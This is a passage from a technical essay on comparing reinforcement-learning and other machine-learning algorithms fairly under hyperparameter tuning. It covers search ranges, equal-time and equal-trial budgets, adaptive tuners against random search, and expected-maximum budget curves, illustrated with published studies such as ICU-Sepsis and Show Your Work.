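| 1 minus momentum | 0.1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Image error, ResNet-50 | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Image error, vision transformer | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Speech word error, DeepSpeech | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Translation score (higher is better) | 31.4 | 31.0 |

The narrow search did better on all eight tasks. With enough trials, the broad search would do at least as well, since it contains every configuration in the narrow one. With only 20 trials, most of its draws fall outside the narrow ranges. On a log scale, the narrow range covers 39 per cent of the broad range for the learning rate and 25 per cent for weight decay, so only about one broad draw in ten has both values inside the narrow ranges. An experimenter would need about 200 broad draws to get 20 such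 configurations, and many of those 20 would still have a poor momentum. Using the narrow ranges therefore helps at least as much as running ten times as many trials, although a paper would report both searches as "20 trials".

Good ranges usually come from earlier runs. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) first searched a large space for each optimiser and used the results to choose a smaller one. In a few cases the choice was poor and another round was needed. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) derived ranges from the best configurations on many other tasks. Ranges wide enough to include the best value for every task were nearly as large as the original space. Leaving out the extreme values shrank the space by more than 90 per cent, so each draw is worth about ten from the original space, provided that the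 smaller space still contains the good configurations for the new task.

The choice of search ranges can easily make a comparison unfair. A researcher who has worked on a new algorithm for months knows which learning rates suit it, but may take the ranges for the older algorithm from a textbook. If both algorithms then get 20 trials, only the last part of their tuning is equal.

Searching the same ranges for both algorithms doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because a learning rate of 0.01 can be moderate for one and far too high for the other. The 2019 study of optimisers recommends choosing separate ranges for each algorithm, as a careful user would, and checks that the best values don't lie near the edges.

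With many hyperparameters, a configuration is likely to have at least one value near the edge of its range by chance. If an algorithm has ten and each is drawn uniformly, 65 per cent of configurations will have at least one value in the outermost 5 per cent at either end of its range. Omi and colleagues therefore compared the best tenth of their trials with all the trials. For the offline algorithm CQL, 83.3 per cent of the best trials had a value near an edge, compared with 78.5 per cent of all trials. The median difference across the algorithms was 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that the ranges were wide enough. The test can't detect ranges that are too wide, or good values that lie far outside them.

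*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* concludes that the tuning procedure, including the search ranges for hyperparameters, should count as part of the algorithm. The ranges then also have to suit the number of trials allowed, since the best ranges for 20 trials may be too narrow for 2,000.

### A worked example: ICU-Sepsis

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, compared five reinforcement-learning algorithms using random search with an equal time allowance for each. Their environment simulates the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and they built it from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients. It is meant for testing algorithms and not for guiding treatment. It has 716 states describing the patient's condition and 25 actions, each a combination of doses of two treatments. The return is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise,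 so the average return is the survival rate. Choosing treatments at random gives a survival rate of 0.78, and the best possible policy gives 0.88.

Sarsa and Q-learning are older algorithms that keep a table of how good each action is in each state. Choudhary and colleagues also used tables instead of neural networks for DQN, SAC and PPO. They allotted each algorithm 72 CPUs for at most four days, or up to 6,912 CPU-hours. They trained each configuration with eight seeds for 300,000 episodes and averaged the return over the last tenth of the episodes. They then trained the chosen configuration with 1,000 seeds for 500,000 episodes.

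| Algorithm | Hyperparameters searched | Configurations tried | Expected quantile | CPU-hours per configuration | Final average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 4 | 2,501 | 0.9996 | 2.8 | 0.79 |
| Q-learning | 4 | 2,263 | 0.9996 | 3.1 | 0.84 |
| DQN | 8 | 2,632 | 0.9996 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| SAC | 11 | 1,162 | 0.9991 | 5.9 | 0.83 |
| PPO | 11 | 3,224 | 0.9997 | 2.1 | 0.86 |

The expected quantile of the best of n draws is n / (n + 1). The CPU-hours are based on the assumption that every search used its full four days. PPO had 2.8 times as many draws as SAC because its runs were faster, but the expected quantile of its best draw is only 0.0006 higher.

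The same ratio would matter much more in a small search. If the 72 CPUs had run for one hour instead of 96, SAC would have had about 12 draws and PPO a little over 32. The expected quantile would then have been about 0.92 for SAC and 0.97 for PPO, and the chance of reaching the top 5 per cent would have been 46 per cent for SAC and 81 per cent for PPO.

The paper is not entirely clear about whether the counts are configurations or runs. The column heading labels them as numbers of hyperparameters, apparently meaning configurations, while the caption labels them as runs. If they are runs, dividing by eight seeds leaves 145 configurations for SAC and 403 for PPO, and the expected quantiles become 0.993 and 0.998, which are still very close.

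A difference in rank could still mean a difference in return if good configurations are extremely rare. If only one configuration in a thousand worked well for each algorithm, SAC's 1,162 draws would have a 69 per cent chance of including one, and PPO's 3,224 draws would have a 96 per cent chance. So the search gives good reason to think that SAC's lower score isn't due to having fewer draws, but doesn't prove this.

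Because the tuning runs were shorter than the final runs, the search may also have favoured configurations that learn quickly. In the final runs, SAC took an average of 324,000 episodes to converge and PPO took 387,000, both more than a tuning run allowed. Tuning for the full 500,000 episodes would have cut the number of configurations by about 40 per cent. SAC would still have had about 700 draws and an expected quantile of 0.9986, so the shorter runs gained very little.

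For each of the five algorithms, at least one of the selected values lies outside the search range that Choudhary and colleagues give.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameter | Stated range | Selected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Q-learning, Sarsa | Final exploration rate (share of random actions) | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 |
| PPO | Entropy coefficient (reward for varied actions) | 0.01 to 1 | 0.005 |
| PPO | Target KL (limit on the change in policy) | None, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 | 0.001 |
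| SAC | Both learning rates | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.025 |

The selected values are mostly round numbers, such as 0.25 and 10,000, and Choudhary and colleagues describe them as approximate. But rounding can't explain a value ten times lower than the bottom of its range. The stated ranges may contain errors, or some values may have come from another search or manual adjustment. If the values didn't come from the random draws, the number of draws doesn't measure how much they were tuned, and the expected quantiles in the table don't apply to them.

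A shared search range can also put an algorithm at a disadvantage. All five algorithms had the same stated learning-rate range, but SAC's selected value is two and a half times the maximum. If that value is better for SAC, a search confined to the range would have missed it, however many draws it made.

### Equal time or equal numbers of trials?

Choudhary and colleagues gave every algorithm the same machine time. The alternative is to give every algorithm the same number of trials. The two rules are connected by

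n ≈ M × H / (k × c),

where n is the number of configurations, M the number of machines, H the hours available, k the number of seeds per configuration and c the average machine-hours per run. With eight seeds, SAC's 1,162 configurations imply about 45 minutes per run, and PPO's 3,224 imply about 16.

An algorithm with slower runs gets fewer trials if the search allowance is a fixed amount of time, and more machine time if it is a fixed number of trials. This conflict arises when each training run is limited by steps, episodes or updates. It disappears when every run has the same wall-clock limit and uses all of it, because a run then takes the same time for every algorithm.

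Experimenters can also change n by choosing k and c differently. Doubling the number of seeds halves the number of configurations. Bergman, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Don't Waste Your Time*, studied a similar trade-off in one-hour random searches for methods that classify rows of data. They scored each configuration by training it several times on different parts of the data. Dropping configurations with poor first scores let the search try 167 per cent more configurations on average and find better ones. Dropping configurations that do poorly on their first seeds would save time in reinforcement learning too, but when results vary a lot between seeds, a good configuration is more likely to be dropped by chance.

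*New spherical codes by tuning an annealing solver* (2026) varies the length of the trials instead. It uses an adaptive search to tune a program that arranges points on a sphere, with 1,920 core-seconds per problem. This time was divided in six ways, from 512 trials of 3.75 seconds to 16 trials of 120 seconds. Results tended to improve as trials lengthened to 60 seconds (32 trials), but were worse at 120 seconds. An equal time allowance can therefore still favour one algorithm if the chosen trial length suits it better.

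#### The case for each rule

Giving each algorithm the same amount of time reflects the situation of someone who has a computer for a fixed number of days and wants the best policy by the end. If SAC's runs take nearly three times as long as PPO's, that person can try only about a third as many configurations with SAC. Giving each algorithm the same number of trials would hide this difference, because a table reporting "200 trials each" doesn't show how long a trial takes.

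Giving each algorithm the same number of trials suits a different question, which is how well the learning rules perform after a similar search. The answer doesn't depend on the computer, so other researchers can repeat the search on faster or slower machines. This approach is common. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which compares algorithms for simulated attacks on computer networks, gives each algorithm 250 trials of at most 5 million steps. But its adaptive search stops a trial early if it is doing worse than the median of earlier ones, so two algorithms with 250 trials each can use different numbers of steps and amounts of time.

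Omi and colleagues also aimed for equal trials, running about 200 for nearly every combination of algorithm and dataset. On Atari games, a form of behavioural cloning that imitates only the better recorded episodes scored highest. It is one of the least compute-intensive methods in the study, so equal time would have given it more trials than most of the other methods, which makes its win stronger than it looks. A win by one of the more compute-intensive methods would have been harder to interpret.

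The choice of rule matters most when the allowance is small. If one algorithm's runs take three times as long as another's, equal time gives it a third as many draws. With 3,000 draws for the faster algorithm and 1,000 for the slower one, the expected quantiles of their best draws are 0.9997 and 0.9990. With 30 and 10 draws, they are 0.97 and 0.91.

#### An algorithm with twice as many hyperparameters

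Suppose that algorithm A has two hyperparameters and algorithm B has four, and that their runs take equally long. Each hyperparameter works well in a third of its range, and a configuration is good only if all its values are. Then 1 in 9 of A's configurations is good, compared with 1 in 81 of B's. With 20 random draws each, A has a 91 per cent chance of finding a good configuration and B has a 22 per cent chance. B would need about 190 draws to match A.

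Equal time and equal trials both give B 20 draws, because its runs take as long as A's, so neither rule compensates for B's larger search space. If B's two extra hyperparameters had no effect on the score, B would need no compensation, because irrelevant hyperparameters don't make random search less efficient.

Penalising B for its extra hyperparameters is reasonable when they matter, because anyone who uses B will face the same difficulty. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* takes this view and describes the number of hyperparameters as a confounding factor that is unavoidable in practice. It reports results for 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on nine tasks. A configuration counted as a failure if it reached the target scores too slowly on average. The failure rate was 85 per cent for AdEMAMix, which has seven hyperparameters, and 1 per cent for DiLoCo, which has fewer.

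But those searches covered very unequal ranges. DiLoCo's main learning rate could vary by a factor of about 3, from 0.0003 to 0.001, while AdEMAMix's could vary by a factor of 10,000. Some of DiLoCo's apparent ease of tuning must come from the narrow ranges, and the experiment can't show how much.

The designers of algorithm B could avoid the problem by recommending fixed values for two of the four hyperparameters. If those values work, B has the same odds as A. Finding them may have taken hundreds of runs that are left out of any comparison. This seems acceptable if the values also work on new tasks, since users then benefit from the earlier tuning without repeating it. But if the designers found the values on the tasks used for the comparison, they have given B a larger tuning budget.

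A larger search space can also make each trial require more computation. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a benchmark of image-recognition tasks, compares a search over two hyperparameters with one over seven. The larger space allowed lower error, but the best configuration was harder to find in the same number of trials. Each trial also took much more computation, because the larger space included the batch size. This extra computation would count under an equal-time rule but not under an equal-trials rule.

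#### An algorithm that is slow only because of its code

Slow code reduces the number of trials under the equal-time rule but not under the equal-trials rule. Jackson and colleagues timed two CQL programs, their own at 9.8 minutes per million updates and the older library at 204. If an experimenter gives each program 100 GPU-hours and scores each configuration with three seeds, each trained for a million updates, the fast program can complete 204 trials and the slow one only 9. The expected quantiles are then 0.995 and 0.90 for the same algorithm. Equal trials is the fairer rule here for judging the algorithm, and equal time would be right only for someone who has to use the older library.

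Multiplying all the times by a constant may not correct for slow code, because the code's effect on speed can differ from task to task. In the AlgoPerf results reported in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, one version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first out of 13 entries when written in the PyTorch framework and fifth when written in JAX. The PyTorch code took about a quarter as long per step as the JAX code on a speech task, but 2.4 times as long on an image task.

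Faster code can also matter less than better tuning. The optimiser Muon does a slow calculation on its largest blocks of weights, and the simplest program repeats it on every GPU. Dividing the work between the GPUs raised Muon's AlgoPerf score from 0.38 to 0.42 with one set of hyperparameters, and from 0.30 to 0.31 with another. Switching from the worse set to the better one raised the score by about 0.09 with the simple program and 0.11 with the faster one.

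When an algorithm is slow because it must do more work, such as planning many steps ahead, better code will remove only part of the delay. Giving each algorithm the same number of trials would then leave out of the comparison the extra computation that the slower one needs. An experimenter can separate inefficient code from necessary work by writing both algorithms in the same framework and measuring where the time goes, as Jackson and colleagues did for offline algorithms when they rewrote them in a single style.

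With independent draws, researchers can also apply both rules to a single search. Choudhary and colleagues could compare SAC's best configuration with the best of PPO's first 1,162 draws, for equal trials, and with the best of all 3,224, for equal time. They would need to take PPO's draws in the order they were drawn, because taking the first to finish would over-represent quick configurations. If PPO won both comparisons, its larger number of draws could not be the reason.

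## Random search against full optimisation and against no tuning

Choudhary and colleagues could reuse part of PPO's search in this way because random search draws each configuration independently. An adaptive tuner uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, so it may find a better configuration with the same budget. Full hyperparameter optimisation takes such a search as far as possible to reach the best attainable score. Other researchers don't tune for individual tasks, because they want to know how an algorithm performs out of the box. Random search with a fixed budget lies between these two approaches and measures the score an algorithm reaches with a given amount of tuning.

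### How adaptive tuners work

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far. The model predicts a score for any untested configuration and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted score and tests the configuration with the highest total. If the model predicts 80 ± 5 for one configuration and 70 ± 20 for another, a multiple of 1 gives totals of 85 and 90, so the tuner tests the second. A multiple of 0.5 gives 82.5 and 80, so it tests the first. The tuner then updates the model with the new result and repeats the process.

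Successive halving starts many short trials and stops the weak ones early. For example, it can train 27 configurations for 1/27 of a full run, the best 9 for 1/9, the best 3 for 1/3 and the winner for a full run. Each round takes as many steps as one full run, so the whole search takes as many as four full runs. Random search could test only four configurations in that many steps. Hyperband repeats the procedure with different starting lengths, in case the shortest trials are misleading. DEHB adds an evolutionary algorithm, which makes new configurations by combining earlier ones.

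Population-based training (PBT) trains a group of agents at the same time, each with its own hyperparameters. At intervals it replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, including their network weights, and alters the copies' hyperparameters. This produces a schedule of hyperparameters instead of one fixed configuration. The original method needs about 64 or more agents. A later version, PB2, uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the changes and can work with as few as four.

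Early stopping can penalise configurations that start slowly. Suppose one configuration has a return of 300 after a tenth of the run and 500 at the end, while another has 100 and then 900. A tuner that compares them at the earlier point keeps the first, which ends up worse. If algorithm A's best configurations learn quickly and algorithm B's learn slowly, the same tuner with the same budget will keep A's and discard B's.

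Short tuning trials can end before the agent starts learning. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) let the number of steps SAC collects before learning range from 0 to 10,000. They set DEHB's minimum trial length to a hundredth of a full run. If a full run had 100,000 steps, the shortest trials would have 1,000 and would end before the first update for about nine in ten values in the range.

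The danger may be smaller in practice. When Eimer and colleagues varied PPO's hyperparameters, good configurations tended to learn quickly and bad ones deteriorated soon after training began. They concluded that tuners that rely on partial runs should not have major problems in reinforcement learning. But this evidence covers only PPO, and a fair comparison also needs early results to be equally informative for both algorithms.

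### Five reasons for random search

The argument for preferring a fixed-budget random search to full optimisation has five premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. Nobody can afford to find the best configuration. Three values for each of 11 PPO hyperparameters already make 177,147 combinations. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested only four hyperparameters at five values each. With 200 seeds, seven versions of PPO and five tasks, this took over 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 GPU-years. However, random search doesn't find the best configuration either. If a tuner gets closer to it with the same budget, the high cost of a full search is a reason to use the tuner.

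2. Nobody could recognise the best configuration, because scores are noisy. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN 250 times with one configuration on Cartpole, a simple balancing task. About 70 per cent of the runs had returns around 20 and the rest around 250, so three seeds would all fail about a third of the time. But random search also keeps the configuration with the highest average, and noise misleads it in the same way. A tuner can at least repeat the doubtful trials. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, repeat a configuration between 2 and 20 times, and stop once even an optimistic estimate of its value is no better than a pessimistic estimate for the best one so far.

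3. Tuners have settings of their own, which Adkins and colleagues call "hyper-hyperparameters". The older method that Che and colleagues improved on repeats every configuration a fixed number of times. Twenty repeats worked better than two on simulated robots, and two worked better than twenty on grid-world tasks. Random search has settings too, though, including its ranges and the number of seeds per trial, and a good choice of ranges can be worth ten times as many trials. Settings make a comparison unfair mainly when someone adjusts them to suit one of the algorithms.

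4. A tuner may suit one algorithm better than another, as early stopping does when only one of them starts slowly. Random search has a bias as well, since it favours algorithms with many good configurations. Suppose an algorithm has a small region of excellent configurations, and scores rise steadily towards it from all sides. Bayesian optimisation could follow the slope, while random search would probably miss the region.

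5. Independent draws can all run at once, and an experimenter can reanalyse them for any smaller budget, as Kurenkov and Kolesnikov did for offline learning. The first ten trials of a longer adaptive search are at best a single example of a 10-trial search, and even that fails if the tuner planned its schedule around the total. Against this, PBT also trains its whole population in parallel, and stored results can make repeated searches free. Shala, Arango and colleagues (2024), in *HPO-RL-Bench*, trained six algorithms on 22 environments with every configuration in their search spaces, so a tuner can look up each result instead of training.

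Compute use, noise and extra settings are therefore problems for random search too. I find the other two reasons more convincing: random search doesn't rely on early results or on a model of the scores, and one set of trials gives the result for many budgets. Both are useful for comparing algorithms, but someone who just needs a good policy has little use for either and would do better with the tuner that finds one soonest.

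### Random search beside adaptive tuners

Eimer and colleagues first gave random search, DEHB and PB2 a budget of ten full runs each. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, and SAC on Pendulum. The scores are returns with the sign flipped, so lower is better. When tuning all 11 of PPO's hyperparameters on Acrobot, DEHB averaged 71, random search 83 and PB2 305. When tuning all seven of SAC's hyperparameters on Pendulum, PB2 averaged 78, DEHB 112 and random search 144.

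Random search was less dependable on Pendulum. With three hyperparameters it averaged 401, because some searches failed to find a good configuration. Such failures are expected with ten draws, which miss even the best fifth of a search space 11 per cent of the time. PB2 was also erratic. In the larger search spaces it usually changed its configuration no more than once during training, so it made little use of its ability to find a schedule.

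These averages come from the seeds that the tuners used to choose the configurations, and many of those configurations did much worse on new seeds. In a second, larger experiment, Eimer and colleagues therefore report scores on ten new seeds. They tuned PPO on three simulated robots from the Brax simulator, and IDAAC, an algorithm designed to generalise, on three Procgen games. Each search had 16 or 64 full runs and used five seeds, and they repeated each search three times. They compared the results with hand-tuned configurations that earlier researchers had published. Higher scores are better here.

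| Task | Hand-tuned | DEHB, 16 runs | Random, 16 runs | DEHB, 64 runs | Random, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,448 | 4,288 | 5,165 | 4,696 | 669 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,904 | 4,928 | 3,646 | 8,039 | 950 |
| Humanoid | 3,235 | 3,167 | 753 | 5,205 | 325 |
| Bigfish | 6.8 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Climber | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Plunder | 11.8 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |

Random search had the highest score on Ant with 16 runs, but it was well behind on most other tasks, and it did worse on all six tasks with 64 runs than with 16. Sampling more configurations can't, on average, make the best one sampled worse, so the larger searches probably chose configurations that happened to do well on the five tuning seeds. However, three searches per task is a small sample.

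Eimer and colleagues conclude that tuners did at least as well as hand tuning with grid search while using less than a twelfth of the budget. That fraction comes from Procgen, where hand tuning took 810 runs and the tuners took 64 (810 / 64 ≈ 12.7). The tuning budget for the Brax baseline is unknown. The conclusion holds for DEHB but not for random search.

Even DEHB's match with hand tuning depends on a lenient ranking rule, under which a method shares first place if its average is within one standard deviation of the best method's average. DEHB's 8.7 on Plunder therefore ties with the hand-tuned 11.8, which has a standard deviation of 5.5. With 64 runs, DEHB's average was higher than the hand-tuned average on only one of the three Procgen games and lower on the other two.

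The size of the saving also depends on what counts as a run. If each of the 64 runs was a configuration trained with five seeds, and the 810 were single runs, the saving would be 2.5-fold (810 / 320). However, the search ranges put the tuners at a disadvantage. One of IDAAC's hyperparameters controls how often its value network learns. The search limited it to values from 1 to 5, so no tuner could have found the hand-tuned values of 32 for Bigfish and 8 for Plunder.

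Random search did better in a broader test. *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with PBT and with SMAC, a Bayesian optimisation program run both with and without Hyperband. Each search had 32 full runs and scored configurations on three seeds. The searches tuned PPO on 21 environments, DQN on 13 and SAC on 8, with 10 to 13 hyperparameters per algorithm.

The two versions of SMAC had the best average scores overall, but only because they beat random search and PBT on DQN. On PPO, none of the four tuners was clearly ahead. On SAC, random search did about as well as SMAC. Becktepe and colleagues found this striking, because SMAC usually beats random search in supervised learning.

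They suggest that scores in reinforcement learning vary too irregularly for a tuner to model well, and give the example of DQN on Cartpole, where some configurations scored high and very similar ones failed almost completely. This explanation is incomplete, since DQN is the one algorithm on which SMAC had a clear lead. It also contrasts with Eimer and colleagues' finding that scores usually change smoothly with the hyperparameters.

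DQN gained from SMAC and PPO did not, so switching from random search to SMAC could improve DQN's position relative to PPO. It's hard to say which search method makes the comparison fairer. Random search may understate what DQN can do, but SMAC gives DQN a benefit that someone using a simpler tuning method wouldn't get.

Becktepe and colleagues report that tuners with early stopping did well in both Shala and colleagues' HPO-RL-Bench experiments and Eimer and colleagues' experiments, while PBT did worst overall. HPO-RL-Bench covers at most three hyperparameters per algorithm, so it can't show how random search performs in the larger spaces where tuners might help most. The 2026 study by Che and colleagues covers 19 combinations of algorithm and environment, but its main comparison is between versions of Bayesian optimisation and leaves out random search.

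### Making the hyperparameters part of the algorithm

Other proposals avoid all tuning for individual tasks, including random search and more elaborate methods. They can be compared using an invented example with two tasks and two algorithms, A and B, which have three configurations each.

| Invented example | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, configuration 1 | 100 | 10 |
| A, configuration 2 | 10 | 100 |
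| A, configuration 3 | 60 | 60 |
| B, configuration 1 | 80 | 80 |
| B, configuration 2 | 70 | 70 |
| B, configuration 3 | 60 | 60 |

Full optimisation on each task gives the best attainable scores, 100 for A and 80 for B. A random search that tries two of the three configurations on each task averages 87 for A and 77 for B.

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, argue against reporting only tuned scores. They imagine an algorithm that treats every weight in its policy as a hyperparameter. Once tuned, it performs perfectly from the first step, because all the learning happened during tuning. Ordinary tuning is a milder case. For example, it can set how much an algorithm explores on a particular task, using data that the reported training run doesn't include.

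Jordan and colleagues therefore require a "complete" algorithm, which needs no input except basic facts about the environment, such as the number of possible actions. An existing algorithm becomes complete when the experimenter adds a rule for setting its hyperparameters. Their own rule draws new values at random from fixed ranges for every run. They then average the scores from all the runs, including those with bad settings. This average, which is the first point on a budget curve, would be 57 for A and 70 for B in the invented example.

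A complete algorithm may also include a tuner, as long as all the tuning fits within the fixed time for one run and nothing carries over to the next. This is close to AlgoPerf's self-tuning track.

Jordan and colleagues tested 11 algorithms on 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs for each combination. Almost all the algorithms were near-optimal with good settings, so tuning them first would have hidden most of the differences. They differed in how often they did well and how often their learning diverged. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, versions of Sarsa and Q-learning that adjust their own learning rates scored 0.46 and 0.44. The next best algorithm scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05, although the order of the lower nine was uncertain.

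This procedure measures how well an algorithm performs without tuning when nobody knows good settings for the task. Adkins and colleagues object that it doesn't reflect how practitioners tune, and someone who draws a terrible learning rate will normally try another. The result also depends heavily on the sampling ranges, and PPO might have done much better with narrow ones centred on its usual settings. Jordan and colleagues would accept this, since they regard better rules for setting hyperparameters as improvements to the algorithm.

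### One configuration for every task

The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark allows tuning but requires each algorithm to use the same configuration on every task. An experimenter trains every configuration on every task with a few seeds, then replaces each score with the fraction of all results on that task that it beats. For each algorithm, the configuration with the highest average across tasks then gets many more runs for the final comparison. In the invented example, A's best single configuration is the third, with an average of 60, and B's is the first, with 80.

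Patterson and colleagues tested four algorithms on six small tasks. DeepQ, a variant of DQN, seemed reliable when they tuned it separately for each task. When they used one configuration for all six, it did worse than choosing actions at random on two of them, because no setting suited every task.

They also tested how often each tuning method ranks the algorithms incorrectly. They trained every configuration 250 times on every task, took the resulting rankings as correct, and simulated 10,000 experiments by drawing smaller samples from these runs. With three seeds per configuration, tuning for each task gave a wrong ranking in 7 per cent of experiments on Cartpole and 54 per cent on Cliff World, a maze with a dangerous edge. With 30 seeds, the ranking on Acrobot was still wrong in 22 per cent of experiments. The cross-environment method used three seeds for tuning and 250 for the final runs,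 and its overall ranking was correct every time.

These error rates don't measure quite the same thing. The cross-environment method's error rate is for a single ranking, averaged over six tasks, and its rankings on individual tasks were less consistent. It also used 250 new runs of each chosen configuration, while the other method had no separate final runs. Even so, the cross-environment method used fewer CPU-hours in total, 1,762 compared with 2,208 for tuning each task with ten seeds.

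The benchmark measures out-of-the-box performance only for tasks that were part of the tuning. When Patterson and colleagues chose configurations on two random tasks and tested them on all six, the ranking of the algorithms varied widely between simulated experiments, even with 100 seeds per configuration. Settings that are a good compromise for known tasks may therefore fail on a new one. The method also penalises an algorithm that needs different settings for different tasks, even if that algorithm is easy to tune, such as one with a single sensitive learning rate.

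### Measuring reliance on tuning

Adkins and colleagues combine two of these measurements. They define an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity as

(average score with the best configuration for each task) − (average score with the best single configuration for all tasks).

They first rescale the scores so that 0 and 1 correspond to the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results on each task. In the invented example, without rescaling, the sensitivity is 100 − 60 = 40 for A and 80 − 80 = 0 for B. Sensitivity measures how much of the best attainable score depends on tuning for each task, not which algorithm is better.

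They used this measure on six modifications of PPO that normalise its inputs or learning signals. Other researchers had recommended some of these to make tuning easier. None of the six clearly both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. The three that normalise the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than usual, raised both the score and the sensitivity.

For two of these three, which scale the advantage by the spread of recent returns, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score. The score with a single configuration is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it must have fallen. These two modifications improve PPO when it is tuned for each task, but make it worse with one configuration for all five.

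Adkins and colleagues probably understate how risky some settings are. They ignored configurations that diverged in more than 10 per cent of runs, and averaged the others over only the runs that didn't diverge. This is reasonable for finding the best configuration, but divergence was one of the main differences between algorithms in Jordan and colleagues' experiment. Including easy tasks on which every configuration does well can also make an algorithm look less sensitive on their measure.

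Two algorithms can be equally sensitive to their hyperparameters even if one has a single hyperparameter that needs tuning and the other has dozens. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count how many hyperparameters someone must tune for each task to reach 95 per cent of the fully tuned score. Some versions of PPO gained little after the first three hyperparameters were tuned, while others improved almost steadily with each one. One of the two modifications that scale the advantage beat ordinary PPO at some numbers of tuned hyperparameters but not at others.

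## Rankings that change with the size of the budget

Changing the number of tuning trials or the length of each training run can reverse a ranking of algorithms. An equal-budget comparison therefore shows which algorithm is better only at the budget tested, and someone with a tenth of that budget, or ten times as much, may be better off with the algorithm that lost. The trials from a single random search are enough to trace how the ranking changes with the tuning budget.

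### Budget curves and how to estimate them

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) introduced budget curves, which plot the expected score of the best of n random configurations against n. It proposed the curves for research on language processing, where papers often reported the best result of a search but not its size. Its method estimates the whole curve from N recorded trials, where N is at least the largest n plotted.

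To do this by hand, sort the scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_N. Imagine drawing n of them at random with replacement, so that the same trial can come up twice. All n draws fall among the lowest i scores with probability (i/N)^n. The best draw is therefore v_i with probability (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n, and the expected best score is

sum over i of v_i × [(i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n].

Suppose that five trials scored 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. At n = 2 the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 38. (One equation in *Show Your Work* divides by n where it should divide by N, so anyone coding the formula from the paper should check it on an example like this.)

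A real search of two configurations would hardly ever draw the same one twice. Of the 25 ordered pairs in the example, 5 repeat a trial, and their average is only 30. The best scores of the other 20 average 40. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, therefore sample without replacement. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, their estimate is

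sum over i of v_i × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

The five trials form ten pairs. The better score is 20 in one pair, 30 in two, 40 in three and 50 in four, so the estimate is (20 + 60 + 120 + 200) / 10 = 40. Tang and colleagues proved that this formula is right on average, and that the earlier formula is too low on average whenever n is above 1 and the scores vary.

The shortfall is larger for algorithms that gain more from tuning. At n = 2, it equals the difference between the second estimate and the mean score, divided by N, which here is (40 − 30) / 5 = 2. The next table uses invented data, in which algorithm A has the five scores above and algorithm B has scores of 38, 40, 42, 44 and 46.

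| Trials, n | A, with replacement | B, with replacement | A, without replacement | B, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 42.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 45.6 |
| 5 | 45.8 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Under both formulas, B is better for a small search and A for a large one. But the curves meet at three trials without replacement, while B still leads at four with replacement. Tang and colleagues found a similar error in simulations based on real results from document classification. With 25 recorded trials, the biased curves ranked a simple network above a recurrent one from n = 20 to n = 25, although the recurrent network, which was harder to tune, was better at those budgets.

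Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) defend the original formula in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, arguing that an estimate that is right on average can still vary a great deal from one search to the next. They ran 100 trials of each of two text classifiers to establish which was better, then simulated searches of 15 to 30 trials. The unbiased formula led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than the original did, and they still recommend the original.

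That test compares the curves at their right-hand ends, n = N, where the unbiased estimate is the best score found, so one lucky trial can decide it. With all 100 trials, the formulas gave very similar curves, so an experimenter who records many more trials than the largest budget of interest can use either formula. The error bars can be unreliable. Tang and colleagues tested 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated by resampling 50 recorded trials, and by n = 20 only about 70 per cent of the intervals contained the true value.

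### Curves that cross and curves that don't

The main example in *Show Your Work* is sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had higher expected accuracy for searches of up to about 10 trials, and a convolutional neural network did better in longer searches. A paper that reported only the best of 50 trials would have led readers to choose the neural network, even if they could run only five trials.

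The horizontal axis can also show time, calculated as the number of trials multiplied by the average length of a run. On another sentiment task, the best way to represent words changed twice as the time budget grew. Fixed word vectors were best for budgets under 2 hours. Between about 6 hours and a day, adding the outputs of a pretrained language model, ELMo, without training it further worked better. With 10 days, training ELMo further on the task gave the best results. An earlier study's finding that further training was the worse choice therefore held only at some budgets.

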